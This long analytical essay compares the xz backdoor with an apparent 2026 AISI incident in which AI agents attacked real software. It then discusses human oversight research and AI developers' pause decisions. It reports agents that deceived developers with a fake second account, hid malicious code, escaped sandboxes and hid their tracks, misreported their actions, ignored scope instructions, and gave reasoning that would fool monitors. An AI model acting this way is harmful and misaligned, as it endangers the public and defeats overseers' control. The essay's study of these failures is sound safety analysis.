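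By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora and some other fast-updating versions of Linux, but not the stable versions that most servers run. If it had spread to those, the attacker could have broken into a very large number of servers, though only those where the login program loaded xz.

Automated checks had not stopped the backdoor. Jia Tan had disguised the malicious code as test files, which a compression project needs and some of which are supposed to look damaged. He put the instructions that activated it only in the release packages, so reviewers of the public code would not have seen them. Google's OSS-Fuzz, a service that feeds open-source programs unusual inputs to find faults, was testing xz. In 2023 Jia Tan got its maintainers to accept a change that made it test xz without a feature the backdoor would later use.

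The memory-checking tool did produce warnings, and developers at Fedora saw them too. Jia Tan gave an innocent explanation, which people wrongly accepted, and issued a second infected release meant to make the warnings disappear. Freund did better because he had a second symptom that the explanation did not cover, and the skill to follow it through unfamiliar code. He also needed the attacker to be a little careless, since a faster backdoor would have given him much less to notice.

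### An argument on GitHub

The second case began in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that measures what advanced AI models could do for an attacker. AISI uses simulated networks in which an AI agent, a model that can use tools and work through many steps on its own, must find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff tested seven models on two of these networks in 122 runs in July 2026. They deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

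In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%, were affected. The figure for Sol was one of 35 runs, and for the other five models none of 44. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left messages, accounts and files in public for others working on the same task, and later agents found and used them.

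In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it could reach its simulated target by infecting a real network-scanning program called myNetwork. It submitted a pull request containing hidden malicious code. It also sent deceptive messages to real developers and tried to manipulate their AI coding tools.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, found the pull request while looking for projects to help with. He had applied unsuccessfully for more than 20 internships and wanted to improve his record on GitHub, which some employers treat as a sign of productivity. He posted a warning that the change contained malware. The agent replied that the change was harmless. It then used a second account, in the name of a German engineer, where it claimed to have reviewed the change independently and urged the maintainer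 to accept it.

Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". According to SC Media, he settled the question by running the code in an isolated environment and using Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to help evaluate it. Both checks supported his accusation, so he stood by it. The maintainer confirmed that the code was malicious and refused it "for security reasons". Demir believed he had been arguing with a human hacker until AISI contacted him.

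AISI gave the maintainer credit for catching the code and mentioned a member of the public who opened it safely. Reuters gave Demir a larger part, reporting that he raised the alarm and the maintainer only eventually agreed. Unlike Demir, the maintainer had the power to refuse the change, but might have accepted it if nobody had objected, especially with two apparently knowledgeable users in favour.

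AISI itself found out on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the agents. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, and they have found no evidence of real-world harm.

### What the test had relied on

AISI cautioned that it had observed a small number of events under unusual conditions, in a configuration the public cannot use, and that it could not say how likely the behaviour was elsewhere. The internet connection was deliberate, so no agent had broken out of its isolated environment. In some runs staff had given the agents the wrong instructions, which made the task look impossible by the intended route. This was only part of the cause, since agents also went out of bounds in some runs with adequate instructions. Nobody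 had told the agents not to deceive people. AISI was also unsure when, if ever, the agent had distinguished real people from characters in an exercise.

Even with those caveats, AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The people involved did not know that a test was under way. AISI had not relied on Demir or the maintainer in any argument that the test was safe. But because the connection was open and nobody was monitoring the agent live, only the model's restraint and the caution of strangers protected the public.

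AISI admitted that it had accepted open internet access when models were weaker and had not revisited the decision quickly enough. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, called the experiment reasonable practice but also thought that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to the phrase "going rogue" because it can hide the human decisions involved, such as asking an AI system to hack and leaving it the means to do so.

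### New controls and later findings

AISI promised three main changes:

- Staff would have to justify internet access for each test, and finer network controls would limit what agents could reach.
- Monitoring would follow each test as it ran and be able to flag or block actions outside its scope.
- Designers would assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the intended solution works.

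AISI also began to audit past tests for similar behaviour, and paused its riskiest cyber tests in the meantime. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that AISI had made the three changes and could resume most testing. AISI had also said it would work with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, on an independent review of the incident. By 17 November it had listed no such review on its blog.

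AISI's later experiments suggest that better instructions alone would not have been enough. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. It often asked for permission first, but no person was there to refuse. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

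The promised monitoring has its own difficulty. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replicated the July test in simulation for AISI. In its written reasoning, the model frequently gave invalid grounds for treating its targets as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* adds that the attack rate did not fall when the researchers edited the agent's notes to say the target was a real person unconnected with the test.

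Other models behaved similarly in AISI's experiments, though not always as often. Anthropic restarted the original run from a chosen point, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Every replay started from a situation that had already led to an attack once, so 83% is weak evidence of how often the model would behave this way in general. All the simulations are also limited because models may act differently if they detect that a setting is artificial.

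Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. But according to the Indian Express, it also acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed it, because the agent's reasoning made the actions look justified. This would repeat the mistake of the developers who accepted Jia Tan's explanation of the memory warnings. Demir also faced a plausible explanation, but he was not misled because he ran the code. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

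### Heroes and mature processes

Software engineers were arguing about dependence on exceptional people long before either case. The Capability Maturity Model, which grew out of the US Defense Department's need to judge contractors, puts organisations that succeed through heroics at its lowest level. Its successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), does the same. An organisation at the first of CMMI's five levels may deliver working software, but it tends to run late and over budget, and it cannot count on repeating a success. At higher levels, organisations plan, standardise and measure their work, so the results depend less on who does it.

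James Bach, a software testing specialist, replied in "Enough About Process: What We Need Are Heroes", a 1995 article in *IEEE Software*. He accepted that processes are useful but denied that they are what makes projects succeed. When a problem is ambiguous and no procedure fits it, somebody has to work out what to do, and he called taking that initiative heroism. A year earlier he had pointed out that some of the most successful commercial software companies would probably rank at the model's lowest level. This counts against the model, although successful companies are a biased sample, as famous rescues are.

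Freund fits Bach's description well. No procedure required a database developer to investigate a half-second delay in somebody else's login program, and a manager concerned only with his assigned work might have told him to leave it alone. But Collin also kept a project going largely by individual effort, and his exhaustion gave the attacker an opening. CMMI's warning was mainly about late and expensive projects, but it also applies to xz. Bach's argument does not explain what should happen when the hero needs a rest and the person who offers to take over is an attacker.

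Jia Tan would have found it harder to slip in the instructions that activated the backdoor if a second person had needed to approve each release, or if Linux distributors had built xz directly from its public code. But a volunteer can't run a process designed for defence contractors, so somebody else would have to supply the labour. Procedures also aren't enough on their own. AISI had them, but its decision about internet access had gone out of date, and somebody needed the initiative to say so.

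### How much many readers are worth

The two catches came at different stages and left different people to thank.

| | xz | myNetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the malicious code | A trusted co-maintainer, after more than two years of contributions | A new account run by an AI agent |
| Independent person who could refuse it | None before release | The maintainer |
| First sign | Slow logins and memory warnings | A student read the proposed change |
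| Stage at which somebody caught it | About five weeks after release | Before the maintainer accepted it |

At myNetwork, open review worked roughly as its defenders say it should, because a bystander supplied information and a maintainer acted on it. At xz, the reviewer was the attacker, and Freund found the backdoor from outside the review process. Public access made both discoveries possible, since Freund could trace the fault through the code and Demir could read a stranger's pull request.

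A simple model shows why this falls short of a guarantee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of n people who come across a malicious change has an independent chance p of noticing it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing a backdoor, 10 people have a 1% chance of detecting it, 1,000 people have a 63% chance, and 10,000 are almost certain to. Popular projects therefore have an advantage over small ones, which makes Demir's appearance at myNetwork especially lucky. But if half of all backdoors leave no sign that outsiders could see, no number of outsiders will catch more than half. Each person's chance of noticing may also fall as the crowd grows, because people assume that somebody else has checked.

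An assigned reviewer who catches half of all malicious changes is as effective as about 693 of these casual readers combined. A safety case could credit that reviewer if there were evidence for the catch rate and somebody made sure every change was reviewed before it went in. Nobody can require the casual readers to examine a change, so the safety case could not credit them.

Automation makes chance a weaker defence. Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust. The agent's campaign lasted a few days and failed partly because the agent had no such reputation, but the security researcher Piergiorgio Ladisa told Reuters that agents could greatly increase the number of attempts. If reviewers had a 95% chance of stopping each of 100 independent attempts, their chance of stopping all of them would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Maintainers will still need to refuse bad changes, and students should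 still be free to question them. But an organisation that tests such agents can control their network access itself, so it has little excuse for leaving that job to Demir.

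## Human overseers of AI systems: the European rule and the experiments

When AI agents attacked real software projects during AISI's tests in July 2026, nobody had the job of watching them live. Companies and public bodies in the European Union will soon have to give somebody that job for many uses of AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out what the overseer must be able to do, and experiments suggest that even trained people often can't do all of it.

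### What Article 14 requires

The duty covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. Some stand alone, such as software for hiring, education or border control. Others are part of a product that already has its own safety rules, such as a medical device. The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

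- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system, with a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

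The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and specifies others for the deployer to carry out. The deployer chooses the overseers, who must have "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. For systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this requirement for policing and border control.

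These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products.

Most of the list in Article 14 calls for ordinary competence rather than exceptional vigilance. A hospital can train a radiologist to interpret a score, and a manager can give her the authority to ignore it. Detecting malfunctions is more demanding, and here the Act is vaguer than aviation law. Under aviation law, an airliner must not require exceptional alertness from its pilots, and test pilots evaluate the aircraft before it carries passengers. Article 14 contains no such limit and no test of whether an average overseer would notice a fault. It mentions automation bias, but a reviewer who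 knows that she tends to trust the machine still doesn't know which of its outputs are wrong.

The overseer is also a late line of defence, because Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity among those requirements. The remaining risks are likely to be those that engineers found hard to foresee or remove.

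The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, suggest that oversight should require only ordinary competence. Recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for built-in limits that the system cannot override and for mechanisms that help the overseer decide if, when and how to intervene. A provider that supplies both depends less on the overseer's vigilance. A provider that supplies only a stop button and a paragraph about automation bias may be relying on exceptional people without admitting it, much as Salem's owner did.

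### Forty heart sounds

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice when an AI system deteriorates. They recruited 48 people, whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, using recommendations that seemed to come from an AI system. The researchers said the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set its recommendations to be right 90% of the time for the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and never for the last ten. During those last ten, they also showed a picture of a different recording from the one playing, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

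Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, but participants accepted 42% of them. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 did.

Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the recommendation, and could then revise their answer. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to keep people from anchoring on the machine's answer. It did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, those who judged first scored 52% and the others 65%. With 24 people in each group, that gap is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so it is better evidence that judging first failed to help than that it did harm.

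Among the people who judged before getting the system's help, the accuracy of first answers did not fall significantly over the four blocks. In the last three blocks, these first answers were more accurate than their final ones, and people often changed a right answer to a wrong one. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell sooner than their trust in the system, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that they doubted themselves before they doubted the AI.

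Oversight did damage even while the system was working well. In the first block the recommendations alone would have scored 90%, nine points more than the people checking them. The earlier formula for discretion gives a rough idea of what went wrong. With f = 0.1,

0.1 × (1 − c) + 0.9 × w ≈ 0.19,

so w was between about 10% and 21%, depending on how many of the wrong recommendations participants caught. Even if they had caught every one, they could have afforded to spoil only 11% of the correct ones before doing more harm than good.

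The experiment always presented the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may explain some of the decline, and the last block changed two things at once. Participants had no patient to examine and no other test results, but they sat in a quiet room with good headphones, could replay each recording as often as they liked, and had nothing else to do. A doctor on a busy ward may face a subtler fault with less time.

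### When human review improves the result

Earlier work had found the same problem outside medicine. Some American judges decide whether to release defendants before trial with the help of software that estimates the risk that they will miss a court date or be arrested again. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to make such predictions with and without the software's score. People who saw the score were less accurate than the score alone, and they were poor judges of both their own accuracy and the software's. The score also tended to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. The participants were not judges, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often courts make such mistakes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, cite it as evidence that oversight can itself introduce errors and bias.

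Human review sometimes helps. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A plausible reason is that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. The heart-sound experiment fits this pattern only partly, since participants who outperformed the AI in the later blocks improved on its recommendations but still did worse than they had unaided.

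MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, had a more encouraging result. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either ordinary screening or screening in which software first scored each image. Two radiologists then read the images with the highest risk scores, and one radiologist read the rest. Results published in 2025 showed that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it. False alarms rose only from 1.4% to 1.5%, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

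MASAI had no group in which the software decided alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added. But oversight in the trial had two advantages that few deployers can count on having together. The radiologists were doing their normal job of looking at images instead of waiting for a machine to fail, and the software directed the second reader to the images where she was most likely to be useful.

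### Automation bias in experienced readers

Experience offers some protection against wrong advice, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

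| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall, if 12 in 40 suggestions are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The suggestions alone would have been right 70% of the time, so only the most experienced readers did better than the system they were supposed to be checking, and only slightly. A real product with that error rate would probably never reach a hospital. But with a better system, a radiologist would see fewer mistakes and might trust it even more.

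Bad advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, by the study's measure, but wrong recommendations made participants much less accurate than they were alone. Participants were more likely to defer to the AI when its output was hard to verify. Explanations did not reliably help and sometimes increased trust in a wrong answer.

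### Forty approvals an hour

An AI agent may repeatedly ask its user for permission to continue. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Part of the problem is simple arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes 40 requests an hour and that a proper check takes four minutes. The number of reviewers needed is

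40 × 4 / 60 ≈ 2.7,

so the work would keep three people busy. A lone reviewer can give each request 90 seconds, or check 15 properly and wave the other 25 through. If a proper check catches 90% of harmful requests, and these are spread evenly through the hour, the second policy catches

15/40 × 0.9 ≈ 34%.

Telling the reviewer to be more careful does not create more minutes. Sorting the requests does help. Suppose that a fixed rule picks out the ten requests an hour that would be hardest to reverse, such as deleting files or paying money, and that these include 80% of the harmful ones. Checking all ten takes 40 minutes, which leaves time for five of the other 30. The reviewer now catches

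0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 5/30) = 75%.

The same reviewer, with the same skill, catches more than twice as many. But somebody other than the agent has to write the rule, because an agent that can label its own actions as harmless can steer the reviewer away from the dangerous ones. The example is also optimistic, since it assumes that the reviewer takes no breaks and that her fifteenth check is as good as her first.

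If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the overseer sees one roughly every three working days. She is right to approve almost every request, so she gets very little practice at refusing.

The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine shows how making a check faster can make it less effective. According to Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 reconstruction of its history, the original design required operators to set up the treatment beside the patient and then type all the settings again at a console outside the room. Operators complained that this was slow, so the manufacturer let them press the Return key to copy each setting. They could then confirm a setting without the second entry that might have exposed a mistake in the first.

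In Texas in 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-rays when the prescription was for electrons. She noticed the mistake, then corrected it and pressed Return through the remaining fields so quickly that the software failed to reset the machine properly, although the screen showed the correct settings. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". Minor stoppages were common, so she pressed "P" to proceed, and the patient received a second massive overdose. He died five months later. Nothing on the screen showed what the machine was actually doing, so reading it more carefully would not have saved him.

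Outside reviewers raised the same concern about Google DeepMind's safety case that a model cannot scheme, meaning secretly work against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports their objection that the argument relied on human oversight without adequately specifying what it would involve in practice. The reviewers also doubted the comparison of AI systems with human employees, because AI systems work faster, may all make the same mistake and can produce more output than people can realistically review. The NRC had made much the same objection at Salem.

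### Losing skill and relying on the machine's account

Overseers may also get worse at the task they oversee, as Bainbridge predicted of plant operators. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* reports on 19 doctors in Poland who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. If lost skill explains most of it, the decline took only months.

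A further weakness is that overseers often learn what an AI system did from the system itself. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) cite experiments in which a language model's step-by-step explanation often did not reflect what had determined its answer. A police officer who reads an AI-written risk summary cannot tell whether the reasons in it are the real ones or merely plausible. The problem is worse with agents, because their reports can conceal failures. According to Mitchell and colleagues, even experienced software developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

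Petrov's successors could compare readings from two satellites, and Demir could run the suspicious code in isolation. An overseer who has only the agent's summary has nothing to check it against. An independent record of which files the agent changed and which messages it sent would probably help her more than training in scepticism.

### Four views of what to do

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by a large international group of experts, treats human oversight as essential in some safety-critical uses and as important wherever a wrong decision could do serious harm, such as in finance, health care and policing. But it says that keeping a human in the loop is often impractical, for example in a chat application with millions of users, and it lists automation bias and the slowness of human decisions among the limits of oversight. Oversight is therefore one layer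 of protection among several. Another is sandboxing, which restricts what an AI agent can access and does not depend on anyone paying attention.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by an international group of AI scientists, accepts that people cannot approve every action an agent takes. It recommends fixed points for human decisions, chosen according to how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. Similar sorting helped the reviewer with 40 requests. It also proposes relaxing the approvals once an agent has shown that it is reliable, which is sensible as long as the agent stays reliable. In the heart-sound experiment, the system performed well at first and then got worse, and most participants did not notice. A deployer who relaxes approvals therefore needs some other way to detect a change.

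Mitchell and colleagues put the overseer's needs first. They want developers to add deliberate friction at important moments and to build displays that help a distracted person catch up. They want deployers to rotate staff, keep their professional skills in use and train them to recognise fatigue. They also warn that developers could train new models on careless approvals and so reinforce behaviour that overseers should have refused. Their diagnosis is well supported, but the remedies need testing one by one. One form of friction, making doctors judge first, did not help Schlicker and colleagues' participants.

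Relins and Birks think human oversight is incoherent for many uses of general-purpose AI, meaning models that attempt any task described in words. With a narrow tool, they argue, the machine supplies a score and the person adds context it lacks, whereas a general-purpose model does the analysis itself. To find a mistake in its summary of a case file, a police officer has to know what a correct summary would contain, and if she has to read the whole file to find out, the summary has saved her no work. They want police forces to prefer narrow tools and to stop using general-purpose AI in operations until there are ways to evaluate it for that work.

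The argument is strong for summaries, where the worst mistake may be an omission, but weaker where checking an answer is easier than producing it. If a report takes an hour to write and ten minutes to verify against a few records, an overseer can check it fully and still save 50 minutes. Relins and Birks also overrate narrow tools. A label of "normal" or "abnormal" is about as narrow as an output can be, yet participants accepted 42% of the labels when all of them were wrong.

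Gaube and colleagues suggest a division of labour that avoids some of these problems. One person corrects individual outputs as they appear, while others study the system's results over days or weeks and can have it retrained or redesigned. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% is hard for one doctor to see in ten patients, especially if she does not learn the true diagnoses until later. Over 200 patients with confirmed diagnoses, errors would rise from about 20 to about 80, and an analyst who compares the numbers every week could notice this without unusual vigilance. Her review comes too late to help patients the system has already misdiagnosed, so it is better suited to slow deterioration than to a single catastrophic mistake.

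### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that an overseer who cannot prevent harm can still serve a purpose by being held responsible for it. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame for an accident despite having had little control over the automated system that caused it, and this protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it. Elish's examples include the operators at Three Mile Island.

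A later case shows how this can happen in court. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the car's safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone, but the software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Uber had switched off the car's original emergency braking while its own system was driving. Uber had also relied on her alone to stay alert for hours when she rarely had to intervene, and the NTSB criticised the company for doing too little to counter its drivers' automation complacency.

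Article 26 offers overseers some protection by requiring deployers to give them authority and support along with the task. Gaube and colleagues warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without the agency to do so. That agency includes having enough time. An employer that gives one reviewer 40 requests an hour, when each needs four minutes, has decided that most will not be properly checked. An investigator should ask about that decision before asking why the reviewer pressed "approve".

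## AI developers: personal judgement or binding procedure

An overseer can reject what an AI system produces, or switch the system off, but she has no say in whether the developer trains or releases it. In August and September 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its newest models and once cancelled a release, without a court or regulator ordering it to. Whether it would do so again under different managers depends on how far it was following a rule rather than somebody's judgement.

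### Two pauses and a cancelled release

The Straits Times' *To slow down or not* recounts how a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their tracks. OpenAI then found signs that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be "Critical" under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks. One way to reach that threshold is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

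OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both events as reasons for the first pause. The company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) on the latest models it planned to release. About three weeks after it restarted its largest training run, another model escaped.

| Decision | What prompted it | What OpenAI stopped | What followed |
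|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack and the signs that Astra was Critical | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
| From 20 September | A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Both resumed on 1 October |
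| Announced 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and exceeded its authority | The release planned for October | OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base |

The August pause came closest to following a rule, because the framework requires stronger safeguards while a Critical model is still in development. But OpenAI itself judges whether a model is Critical, and it also stopped work the rule did not cover. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had always promised to act "if we felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

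In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating but judged the new safeguards good enough for release. Astra had never tried to break into surrounding systems in tests where GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of cases. But in AISI's later simulations, Astra completed supply-chain attacks more often than Sol, though that count also reflects how skilled a model is. Two careful sets of tests can therefore leave managers room for personal judgement.

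The decision to cancel the release depended even more on judgement. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a "trade-off" and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had sometimes misreported its actions, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. These are good reasons to hold a model back. But if managers don't say in advance where the bar is, outsiders cannot tell whether they have lowered it for the next model.

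### Who can say stop

*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which evaluates models and reports to the company's leaders and to a safety committee of the board. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It adds that the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board's committee, which leaves it unclear when that review or oversight is mandatory.

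A board may also have a formal power that it cannot use in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within five days. A director who wanted to block a release would remember this, even though the dispute was not over a particular dangerous model.

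The response to an alert during training now depends less on individual courage. When OpenAI's monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under the August rule, people still had to carry out the pause themselves, although eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes it as an immediate halt.

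The rule matters because it changes what happens when nobody is sure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 alerts include 5 real dangers. If runs continue unless somebody objects, and people object in time to 80% of the real dangers, then

5 × 0.2 = 1

gets through. If runs stop unless the teams clear them, and the teams wrongly clear 5% of the real dangers, then

5 × 0.05 = 0.25

get through on average. The price is needless pauses. If the teams cannot clear a fifth of the 95 false alarms in time, they will interrupt 19 sound runs. Managers who resent those interruptions may press the teams to clear alerts faster, and if wrong clearances rise to 20%, the rule stops no more real dangers than waiting for objections did.

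Monitoring caught the September escape. During the pause that followed, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences, and some agents escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company says it fixed the flaws they used and found no easy way for agents to escape without its monitors detecting them.

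Outsiders had to take much of this on trust. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not disclose it until 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found an exploit that could have let an agent take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

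### Pledges that a company can rewrite

Long before 2026, AI companies had promised to halt development under certain conditions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes these early policies, which the companies could update as they learned more about the risks. Anthropic even committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026.

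Anthropic's reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe, because the less careful developers would set the pace. The argument has some force, since a pause by one company does not remove the danger if a rival reaches the same capability a few months later with weaker safeguards. The company that paused may also have lost its influence over how others behave.

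Every developer can use this argument. If two companies are roughly level and each will pause only with a clear lead, neither will pause, even if both would rather stop. OpenAI's pauses show that a company will sometimes stop alone, but one lasted two weeks and the other 11 days. They are weak evidence about whether a company would accept a pause long enough to put it a generation of models behind.

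Some revisions are sensible, since nobody in 2023 could have written a good rule for every agent of 2026. But an AI developer can mostly decide for itself whether to revise its own pledge, whereas Boeing would have to persuade the FAA before changing the requirement that its aircraft be flyable without exceptional skill, even if Airbus had moved ahead.

California law limits this freedom a little. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A developer may still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how the company meets such laws. The company kept the practices that go beyond those laws in its Preparedness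 Framework, so failing to follow them may not be illegal.

### What staff can do

An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous can object internally. This is quick, and she can use evidence she could not show outsiders. But her managers can overrule her, and the public may never hear of it.

She can also resign. David Robinson, who led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Robinson's argument that AI companies should run "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with enough redundancy to absorb ordinary human mistakes. As far as Robinson knew, he had not met a single colleague in three and a half years who had experience of making aircraft or reactors safe. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices, according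 to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

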